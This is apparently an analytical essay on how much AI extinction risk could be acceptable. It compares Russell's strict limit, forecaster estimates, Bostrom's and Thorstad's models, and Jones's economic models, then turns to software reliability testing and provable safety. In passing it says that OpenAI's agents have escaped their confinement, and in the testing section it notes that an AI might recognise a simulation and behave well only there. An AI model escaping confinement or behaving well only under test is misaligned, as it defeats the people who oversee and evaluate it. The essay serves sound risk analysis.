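The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because disbelief risks an infinite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the debate about AI. If extinction is an almost unlimited loss because it prevents all future lives, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary loss.

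Suppose extinction would prevent 10^17 future lives, the figure Adrian Kent used for particle colliders. A one in 10^15 chance of extinction would then mean 100 expected deaths. Nobody could rule out a chance that small for a new vaccine or a radio signal sent into space, so a limit based on this reasoning would prohibit both. It would also prohibit banning the vaccine, since without it some plague might, with a similarly tiny probability, end humanity. We cannot tell which of two such probabilities is larger, so the limit would prohibit almost every option and give us no way to choose between them.

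An estimate of 10% doesn't depend on this kind of arithmetic. It implies 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, without counting future lives. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million would still act on it. So would someone who capped the value of humanity at ten million lives, because a 10% risk would still mean an expected loss of one million.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about a 1% risk of losing billions of lives, which they say would lead governments to consider drastic steps such as stopping AI development. Acting on a 1% risk of that size is ordinary expected-value reasoning, not Pascal's wager. Their real objection is that nobody has justified the 1% figure. Better evidence could answer that objection, but it would not fix the argument about the vaccine.

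The objection does apply to anyone who concedes that the chance is minuscule but would still give up anything to stop AI because so much is at stake. It also applies to Kent's limit of 10^-22 a year, which hardly any activity could be shown to meet. Stuart Russell's looser limit is a harder case. A one in 100 million chance of extinction each year means 80 expected deaths a year among living people, and governments take risks of about that size seriously when they pay astronomers to look for asteroids. A political scientist argues in *We’re all going to die?* that even minuscule odds of extinction are worth discussing. But telescopes are cheap, and spending a little money on a small risk is easier to justify than giving up a very valuable technology to remove the last one in 100 million, which would need a much stronger argument.

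### Whether a strict limit needs good estimates

Defenders of Russell's limit can reply that they don't need to know the risk accurately, only that it is above the limit. An estimate of one in 10,000 a year is 10,000 times the limit of one in 100 million, so even if that estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit.

The table tests this with estimates from the two Forecasting Research Institute studies. It spreads each estimate evenly over the years to 2100 and compares it with Russell's looser limit and with Britain's upper limit on individual risk to the public, which is one in 10,000 a year. The 2022 figures are for extinction, and the 2023 figures are for existential catastrophe, which is slightly broader.

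| Group | Estimate by 2100 | Annual risk, if even | Compared with one in 100 million | Compared with one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% | 0.29% | 290,000 times | 29 times |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.039% | 39,000 times | 4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.0049% | 4,900 times | Half |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.0016% | 1,600 times | A sixth |

All four groups' estimates are far above Russell's limit, so their disagreement makes no difference to him. With a limit of one in 10,000, whether the risk is acceptable would depend on which groups are right, since the first two groups' estimates are above the limit and the last two groups' are below it. Accurate estimates therefore matter most to people who want a looser limit, and Russell can do without them only because he chose a very strict one.

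In a comment on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher in AI risk recommends settling the decision threshold first, because p(doom) matters only for particular decisions. If a decision would be the same at 0.1% and at 20%, nobody has to work out which figure is right.

The survey figures may understate the risk that a limit should cover. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that p(doom) reflects both the danger of AI and the efforts people are expected to make to control it. A superforecaster might say 0.38% partly because she expects governments to intervene. It would be circular for a government to cite her figure as a reason not to intervene.

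The sceptics can answer that all four numbers are guesses and the true risk might be one in a trillion, but uncertainty makes it harder to get below a strict limit. Suppose you are 99% sure that AI cannot cause extinction, and give a 1% chance to the superforecasters' median being right. Your estimate is then 1% of their 0.0049% a year, or about one in two million, which is 49 times Russell's limit. To get below the limit, you would have to give the superforecasters less than one chance in 4,900 of being right. For Evan Hubinger's estimate of about 1.05% a year, that chance would have to be less than one in a million. Few people could justify being that confident about a technology that does not exist yet.

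Yet this argument is too broad, because it would rule out any technology if nobody could put a firm upper bound on its extinction risk. Suppose somebody claims that a new kind of mobile network has a 1% chance a year of wiping out humanity. Anyone who gives the claim a one in a million chance of being true already has to accept a yearly risk of one in 100 million. The network's owner would have to disprove the claim with near certainty, and another critic could then invent a new one. Biologists in the 1970s could not calculate a firm upper bound on the risk from gene splicing, and a rule this strict might have stopped the work that later gave people with diabetes human insulin made by bacteria.

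Russell's defenders could apply the limit only to dangers that pass an initial test. They might ask for a plausible mechanism, support from experts who gain nothing by raising the alarm, and warning signs in real systems. By these criteria, the danger from superintelligence is much more credible than the danger from a mobile network, since developers intend superintelligence to exceed human abilities and OpenAI's agents have already escaped their confinement. Sceptics could still object that the test requires a judgement about probability, but it is an easier judgement. A regulator would have to decide whether the danger is credible, without choosing between 1% and 10%.

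Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Embedded evaluators and research on controlling AI could plausibly help in both cases. A long halt would sacrifice a great deal if the risk is negligible, and unrestricted development could be disastrous if it is not.

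## Whose losses count, and how expected-value calculations reach opposite limits

Bostrom's surgery model, which counts only people who are already alive, can justify an extinction risk of up to 97%. In 2003 he counted everybody who might ever live, and concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. He multiplied probabilities by values both times, but got different answers because he changed whose lives had value and what people would lose by waiting.

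The simplest calculation counts only people alive today. As in Gowers' example, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million expected lives, roughly the number of people who die worldwide in seven weeks. If a successful superintelligence would end those deaths, cutting the risk by a full percentage point would justify a delay of about 1.3 years.

### Adding future generations

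The 2003 argument began with the claim that, if people could settle the galaxies around our own, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. This is a weaker reason to hurry than it seems, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay people might choose would last only years or decades.

Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of *D* years would lose *D*/10^9 of its value, and one percentage point of extra safety would add 1% of it. The loss and the gain are equal when

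*D* = 0.01 × 10^9 = 10 million years

This is nearly eight million times the delay that the count of present lives supports.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), showed that the argument doesn't need space travel. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, each for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 100 million expected lives.

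He also considered minds that run on computers, and estimated that the future could hold at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, making the future safer by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives, but his figures give 10^30. The error makes no practical difference, because either number outweighs any benefit to people alive today.

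His rule of thumb is that anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Ord describes similar stakes in *The Precipice*, writing that the Earth will remain habitable long enough for millions of future generations and that people who reached other worlds could have trillions of years.

Neither philosopher derives a risk limit from these numbers, but we can work one out for a simple choice. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would save all eight billion living people from death, while waiting would let them die of ordinary causes but produce a perfectly safe system later. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the highest risk worth taking today is about

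8 × 10^9 / 10^16 = 8 × 10^-7

or a little under one in a million. With 10^52 future lives, it is about 10^-42. Russell's one in 100 million would be right for a future of 8 × 10^17 lives. Nobody can estimate the number of future people well enough to prefer that figure to the others, so the calculation supports a very strict limit without supporting his in particular.

The result also depends on people eventually building a safe system. If most of those future lives could exist only with the help of superintelligence, never building it would lose them too. Someone who counted future people and believed the choice was between building it now and never building it might accept a high risk.

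### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, objects that these calculations rest on the assumption that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present danger. He accepts that future people count and that expected value is the right method. But if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it will probably not last long enough for most of those people to be born.

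In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The whole future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the century itself and everything expected afterwards. The gain is therefore

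*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

If the same risk continues every century, removing all of this century's danger would be worth no more than one additional century, whether that danger was 20% or 2%. With Bostrom's population of one billion and a continuing risk of 20%, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 would save 50 expected lives instead of 100 million.

A future that keeps improving is worth more, but high risk still lowers its value. If each century's value were proportional to the square of its number, counting the present century as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth about 4.5 times the present century. At a risk of 0.2%, the same proportional cut would be worth nearly 50,000 times the present century.

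Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8. To have even that chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. Many people who worry about extinction put the present risk at 15% to 20% a century. By their estimates, achieving this seemingly tiny reduction would require making the world about 100,000 times safer and keeping it that way.

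He also objects to calculations that consider one danger and ignore the rest. In one estimate, preventing biological disasters cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. When he included a total extinction risk of 20% a century from all causes, the cost rose to between $50 and $200.

An important exception is the "time of perils", a hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. If this century had a 20% risk and every later one had a risk of one in 10,000, surviving this century would be worth 10,000 centuries, and removing its risk would be worth 2,000. *High risk, low reward* calls the hypothesis questionable. Superintelligence might make it true, since a safe system could protect people from wars and new pathogens. A failed launch would then lose a long and safe future, so the argument for making the launch safe would be much stronger.

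*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Uncertainty about the future risk matters a great deal here. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The expected value of surviving this century is then

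0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000 centuries

Almost all of the expected loss comes from the unlikely case in which the future is safe. Thorstad's argument therefore justifies dismissing future generations only for someone who is nearly certain that the risk will remain high. Even then, AI that caused extinction would kill eight billion living people, so his argument can remove only the astronomical part of the loss.

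### How long to run an AI that makes people richer

Unlike the calculations so far, which weigh only lives, one by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs lives against wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People decide how many years to run it, and if they survive, they keep their higher consumption forever.

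The answer depends on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. Running the AI for one more year puts 1% of everybody's life at risk, which is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The gain is 10% of consumption, which exceeds that loss, so the AI is worth starting.

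As people get richer, they have more to lose from dying and less to gain from additional goods, so the ratio rises. They should stop when

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

Here the right-hand side is 10% / 1% = 10, so people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon they get there depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

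| Curvature | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The rule doesn't depend on the number of people or the weight given to future years. Everyone who might die would otherwise have become richer, so counting more people multiplies the loss and the gain equally. Including future generations therefore makes no difference in this model, although it made an enormous difference in Bostrom's, where delay gave up only a tiny fraction of the future.

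Jones also tries a yearly extinction risk of 2%. Each year of using the AI then brings a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so for every curvature in the table, people should never switch it on. With log utility (γ = 1), doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% lowers the total risk worth accepting from 33% to zero. The break-even point is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, not far above the 1.05% that Hubinger's estimate implies. Jones says that he made up the 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off.

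The limit also varies with wealth. If γ is 2, the ratio is about 2.5 for someone with half the average American consumption, who would start the AI at a yearly risk of up to 4%. For someone with twice the average, the ratio is 13 and the limit is below 0.8%. A poor person and a rich person could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to run the AI, because the poor person needs the money more.

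### When AI also lengthens lives

A second model in the same paper replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme form of what economists call a singularity. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
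|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only about 7%. A year of life at present American consumption scores 6 for wellbeing, death scores 0, and no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7. Someone who expected consumption to stay at its present level would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction for unlimited wealth. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that benefit anyway, which cuts the limit to one in 14.

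Longer life has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which by itself would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern the chance of being alive. For anyone who thinks the value of extra wealth falls quickly, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on whether AI would deliver medical advances.

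Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the limit. Suppose γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress. When Jones lowers the rate at which he discounts the future, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would benefit from longer lives.

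The 91% depends partly on Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate, under which a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If the same number of people were born each year instead, doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. Both figures assume that people can get the longer lives only by taking this risk now. If they could wait a few decades and launch a safe system, nearly all the future generations would still benefit, and only the people who died during the wait would miss out.

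Jones acknowledges that safety research could make waiting the best choice. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had caused it to calculate the best pauses incorrectly. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could make the limits stricter.

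### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Governments usually decide how much to spend on reducing a danger by using the value of a statistical life, the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, about the figure that US agencies use.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit the spread of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

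The best amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share would be 29.5%.

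All these inputs are uncertain, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. When he counted only living people, the best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Under the assumptions of his main example, the best share is zero once the risk over the decade falls below about 0.24%.

That is roughly one in 4,000 a year, about 24,000 times Russell's looser limit. People stop spending at that point because another dollar buys too little safety, so it would be misleading to call the level safe. If safety research were 1,000 times more effective, they should continue until the risk was 1,000 times lower. At the standard value of life, removing a risk of one in 100 million is worth ten cents to each American, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require Russell's limit only if developers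 could meet it cheaply.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley welcome this more modest result. They argue that a case based on future generations is unsuitable for a democratic government, because it would require reducing the risk even if present citizens had to make extreme sacrifices. Standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without requiring such sacrifices.

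### Never staking everything

Some people state an acceptable risk without using a model to calculate it. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe if everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That amounts to 160 million expected deaths. His 2% is close to Jones's limits for people who quickly lose interest in extra wealth, but Aaronson based it on how much he valued knowledge.

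The blogger Scott Alexander replied that no gamble is good enough to justify staking everything. He accepted that technology is usually an excellent bet and that people had been too cautious about nuclear power. But most technologies can fail without ending civilisation, so people can absorb the loss and try something else.

Alexander based his argument on the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of their money gamblers should bet. Suppose a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, and heads doubles whatever you stake. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, about 58 times the starting amount after ten tosses. But you would have a 94% chance of losing everything, and the high average comes from the few cases in which you win every toss. For this coin, the Kelly rule is to bet half your money each time. You can then never go broke, and in the long run you will almost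 certainly end up richer than someone who bets any other fixed share.

The rule follows from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no prize can make up for any chance of losing everything. Jones also uses a logarithm in the case where γ is 1, but his acceptable risk is 33%. He gives death a value of zero and life today a value of six, so extinction is a very large but finite loss. Two people who agree about how the value of extra wealth declines can therefore reach limits of zero and 33% if only one of them considers the end of humanity infinitely bad.

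The Kelly criterion also recommends splitting favourable bets into smaller ones. Companies could do this by releasing limited systems and learning from them, but they cannot launch a superintelligence that endangers only a tenth of humanity, so at some point they can no longer split the bet. People who refuse to build superintelligence still face nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If extinction is infinitely bad and every option carries some chance of it, the only sensible choice is the option with the smallest chance.

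### When waiting is dangerous too

A model published by Binder in 2021, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, finds the launch date that meets this aim. Let *b* be the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence causes extinction, and let *s* be the chance that a superintelligence launched today would be safe. A safe system would end the other dangers, and an unsafe one would kill everyone. Waiting a year raises *s* by some proportion, but it also lowers the chance that anyone is still around to launch by the proportion *b*. The best date is therefore when

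yearly improvement in *s* / *s* = *b*

In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so the first year's wait improves *s* by 2.5%. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly better, and people should keep waiting for about 29 years, until the launch risk has fallen to roughly 1%.

Bostrom's model has almost the same rule, but with the same rate of safety progress it gives a launch threshold of 19% risk. The difference comes from what each model counts as a loss during the wait. Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals, at 2.5% a year. Binder counts only human extinction, so the deaths of people who grow old during those 29 years have no weight as long as humanity survives.

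The limit depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk were only one in a million a year, about Ord's estimate for all natural hazards, the launch risk would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A launch limit of one in 100 million would be justified only if the background risk were about one in a billion a year. Anyone who thinks nuclear war or engineered pandemics pose a greater risk than that would do better to launch before the launch risk falls that low, as long as a safe superintelligence would remove those dangers. If safety research stopped making progress, the rule would favour launching at almost any risk, since a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone.

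A government that cared mainly about its own survival would launch sooner. If it estimated a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it should launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. Safety research could then leave humanity worse off. A technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% would persuade this government to launch at once, even though humanity would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

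The table lists the assumptions that most affect the limit. Every figure is a total risk, either from one launch or over the time that people run the AI.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only living people count, and the alternative is never launching | 97% | Success adds more than 1,000 years to each life |
| AI brings only wealth, which loses its value slowly | 33–35% | People keep benefiting as they get richer |
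| AI brings only wealth, which loses its value quickly | 2–5% | Even infinite wealth adds little to a good life |
| Wealth loses its value quickly, but AI halves the death rate | 26.5–29% | Longer lives offset the chance of losing them |
| Only humanity's survival counts, other dangers add 0.1% a year, and the launch risk falls by 10% a year | About 1% | Beyond this point, waiting adds more danger than it removes |
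| 10^16 future lives count, and a safe system will come later | Under one in a million | Saving everyone alive is small beside losing the future |
| Extinction is infinitely bad, and a safe alternative exists | Zero | No finite benefit can make up for it |

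## Whether a risk of one in 100 million could ever be shown

Several of the arguments for strictness lead to limits of one in a million or lower, and a government could write Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year into law. Developers would then have to show that their systems met it. For decades, engineers have had to show that aircraft and reactors meet limits about as small.

### What failure-free testing can show

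The most direct evidence would be a long record without failures. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing every year and runs for *n* years without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* years without a failure, statisticians treat 3/*n* as an upper bound on the annual risk, with 95% confidence, because a higher risk would very likely have caused at least one failure by then. To lower this bound to one in 100 million, testers would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Ten safe years would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, using the exact formula that 3/*n* approximates.

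Running 300 million copies of an AI model for a year could produce 300 million system-years of testing, but these would not be separate trials, because the copies would share the same flaws and might act together. Russell's limit also covers all AI systems together, and nobody would survive a failure to record it. Since there is only one world to test them in, each calendar year counts as one trial.

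Even for ordinary software, such a low risk would be hard to show by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

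Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If later fixes continued this trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Real software does contain very rare bugs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

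Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believed before the test. If the observer had no view at all and then saw the software run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After ten years without a failure, the software would have an even chance of lasting another ten, and a one in 11 chance of failing in the next year. For that chance to fall to one in 100 million, the software would have to run without failure for about 100 million years. Someone who already had strong reasons to trust the software could reach the same conclusion much sooner, but nearly all of their confidence would come from those reasons.

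A developer's past successes are only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. Under similar assumptions, if a company has used a method *n* times and succeeded every time, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a one in 12 chance of being unsafe. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which would hardly be true of the first superintelligence.

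Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject a single numerical ceiling for all systems, because some reactor protection systems could consist of a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control needs huge networks of interacting programs. They add that faster computers can simulate far more operation than was possible in 1990, so the main doubt is now often whether the simulation is trustworthy. That doubt would be serious for a capable AI system, which might recognise a simulation and behave well only there.

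### Small probabilities from redundant parts

Aviation and nuclear engineers produce risk estimates as low as one in a billion, mostly by calculation. They measure how often each part fails, which takes a reasonable amount of time, and then multiply those rates together.

Suppose a reactor has four backup cooling pumps, any one of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, all four will fail together once in 100 million attempts. Engineers can estimate that risk by testing each pump a few thousand times, without waiting for all four to fail at once. But if one attempt in 10,000 happens during a flood that disables every pump, the true risk is about one in 10,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the plant's backup power.

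Engineers can reduce such shared failures by putting pumps in separate buildings with separate power supplies. Software is harder to separate, because its failures come from mistakes in people's reasoning. One approach is to have three teams write the same program and let a majority vote decide each output. If each version fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, independently of the others, the system fails on about

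3*p*^2

If *p* is one in a million, this is three in a trillion. A system that runs once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, which the researchers ran on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them, but different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle, so a version is more likely to fail on an input if another version has failed on it.

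A long test may not reveal the dependence. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were instead once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk more than 300-fold.

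Regulators have partly accepted that they cannot verify such numbers for software. In the early 1990s, British guidelines for nuclear power did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excluded software faults. The guidance for certifying aircraft software described good practice but set no failure probability, because its drafters did not trust the methods for estimating one. A regulator can therefore set an unusually strict limit while accepting much weaker evidence that it has been met.

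Aircraft have a great advantage because fleets eventually fly enough hours for regulators to check the claimed failure rate. If the actual rate is too high, regulators find out from accidents and can ground the fleet.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Someone who cannot test a probability has to argue for it, and any argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this possibility. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

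P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report estimates only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its own reasoning is right. Suppose a developer's report puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion a year. We think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The total is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

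or just over one in a million. If the report had claimed one in a trillion, or no risk at all, the total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. This is 100 times Russell's looser limit.

The table gives the yearly risk that remains when the argument, if sound, would reduce the risk to zero.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Yearly risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
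|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

An argument would meet Russell's limit only if its chance of being flawed were at most one in a million, assuming the risk in the first column, which is close to Hubinger's estimate.

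Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite a study of retracted (formally withdrawn) papers in a large biomedical database. It estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. To gauge how often people make arithmetic errors, they looked at hospitals, where staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong despite having every reason to be careful. They think it reasonable to assume a one in 1,000 chance of a slip in each simple calculation. An argument with 100 such calculations would then have nearly a 10% chance of at least one slip, though many slips would be harmless.

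Besides correct arithmetic, a safety argument needs an adequate general theory and an adequate model built from it. If each of the three had a 99.9% chance of being right, the argument would still be flawed about three times in 1,000. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb got the model wrong by treating one form of lithium as inert.

Some very low estimates of the space shuttle's risk were clearly wrong. Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to one in 100. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

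Allowing for unknown errors should raise an estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk could be much higher but barely lower. For the same reason, someone who argues that extinction is 99.9% certain should lower that figure. With a moderate estimate, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher.

A second argument can help. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk when both fail is one in 1,000, the overall risk is one in a billion, which meets Russell's limit. This is the same method as the four pumps, and it has the same weakness, which is that the flaws may not be independent. If one flaw in 20 affected both arguments, perhaps because both assumed that a model's stated reasoning reflects its real reasoning, the overall risk would rise to about one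 in 20 million, five times the limit.

### Proving safety mathematically

A mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number of untested cases, so some researchers hope to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell and Max Tegmark co-wrote, describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states exactly what must not happen. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or gives a bound on the probability that it does.

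For example, suppose the specification for a factory robot is that its arm must never hit a person. The arm can stop within 0.2 seconds, moving at most 0.3 metres as it does. In the world model, people move at up to 3 metres a second, so a person covers at most 0.6 metres in that time. If the arm starts to stop whenever anyone comes within a metre, it will stop before the two can meet, because together they cover at most 0.9 metres.

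The proof is correct, but it can't show that people never run, and a person running at 6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres and may still be hit. The specification also has a gap, because the arm could throw a tool at someone without touching them. Littlewood and Strigini made the general objection in 1993, writing that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, while accidents happen to the actual product in the real world.

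*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the world model can be incomplete, but should include every effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also err towards overestimating the danger. In the factory, engineers could assume that people move at up to 13 metres a second, faster than anyone has ever run, and make the arm stop when someone comes within 3 metres. The proof would then hold for everyone, even though the engineers know almost nothing about how people walk.

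This reply works well when the danger has a natural maximum, as with running speed and nitrogen fusion, but nothing similar limits the harm a superintelligence might cause. If a cautious modeller assumed that any message might persuade its reader to do anything, no system that talks to people would pass. The approach therefore looks more promising for an AI system with a narrow job, such as controlling a power grid. A developer who had to prove safety might build several narrow systems instead of one general superintelligence.

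*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models that people can check formally and that an AI system revises as it learns, when they don't match reality. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by simplifying the world. However, Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in a system's observations, memory or planning can still lead to dangerous decisions.

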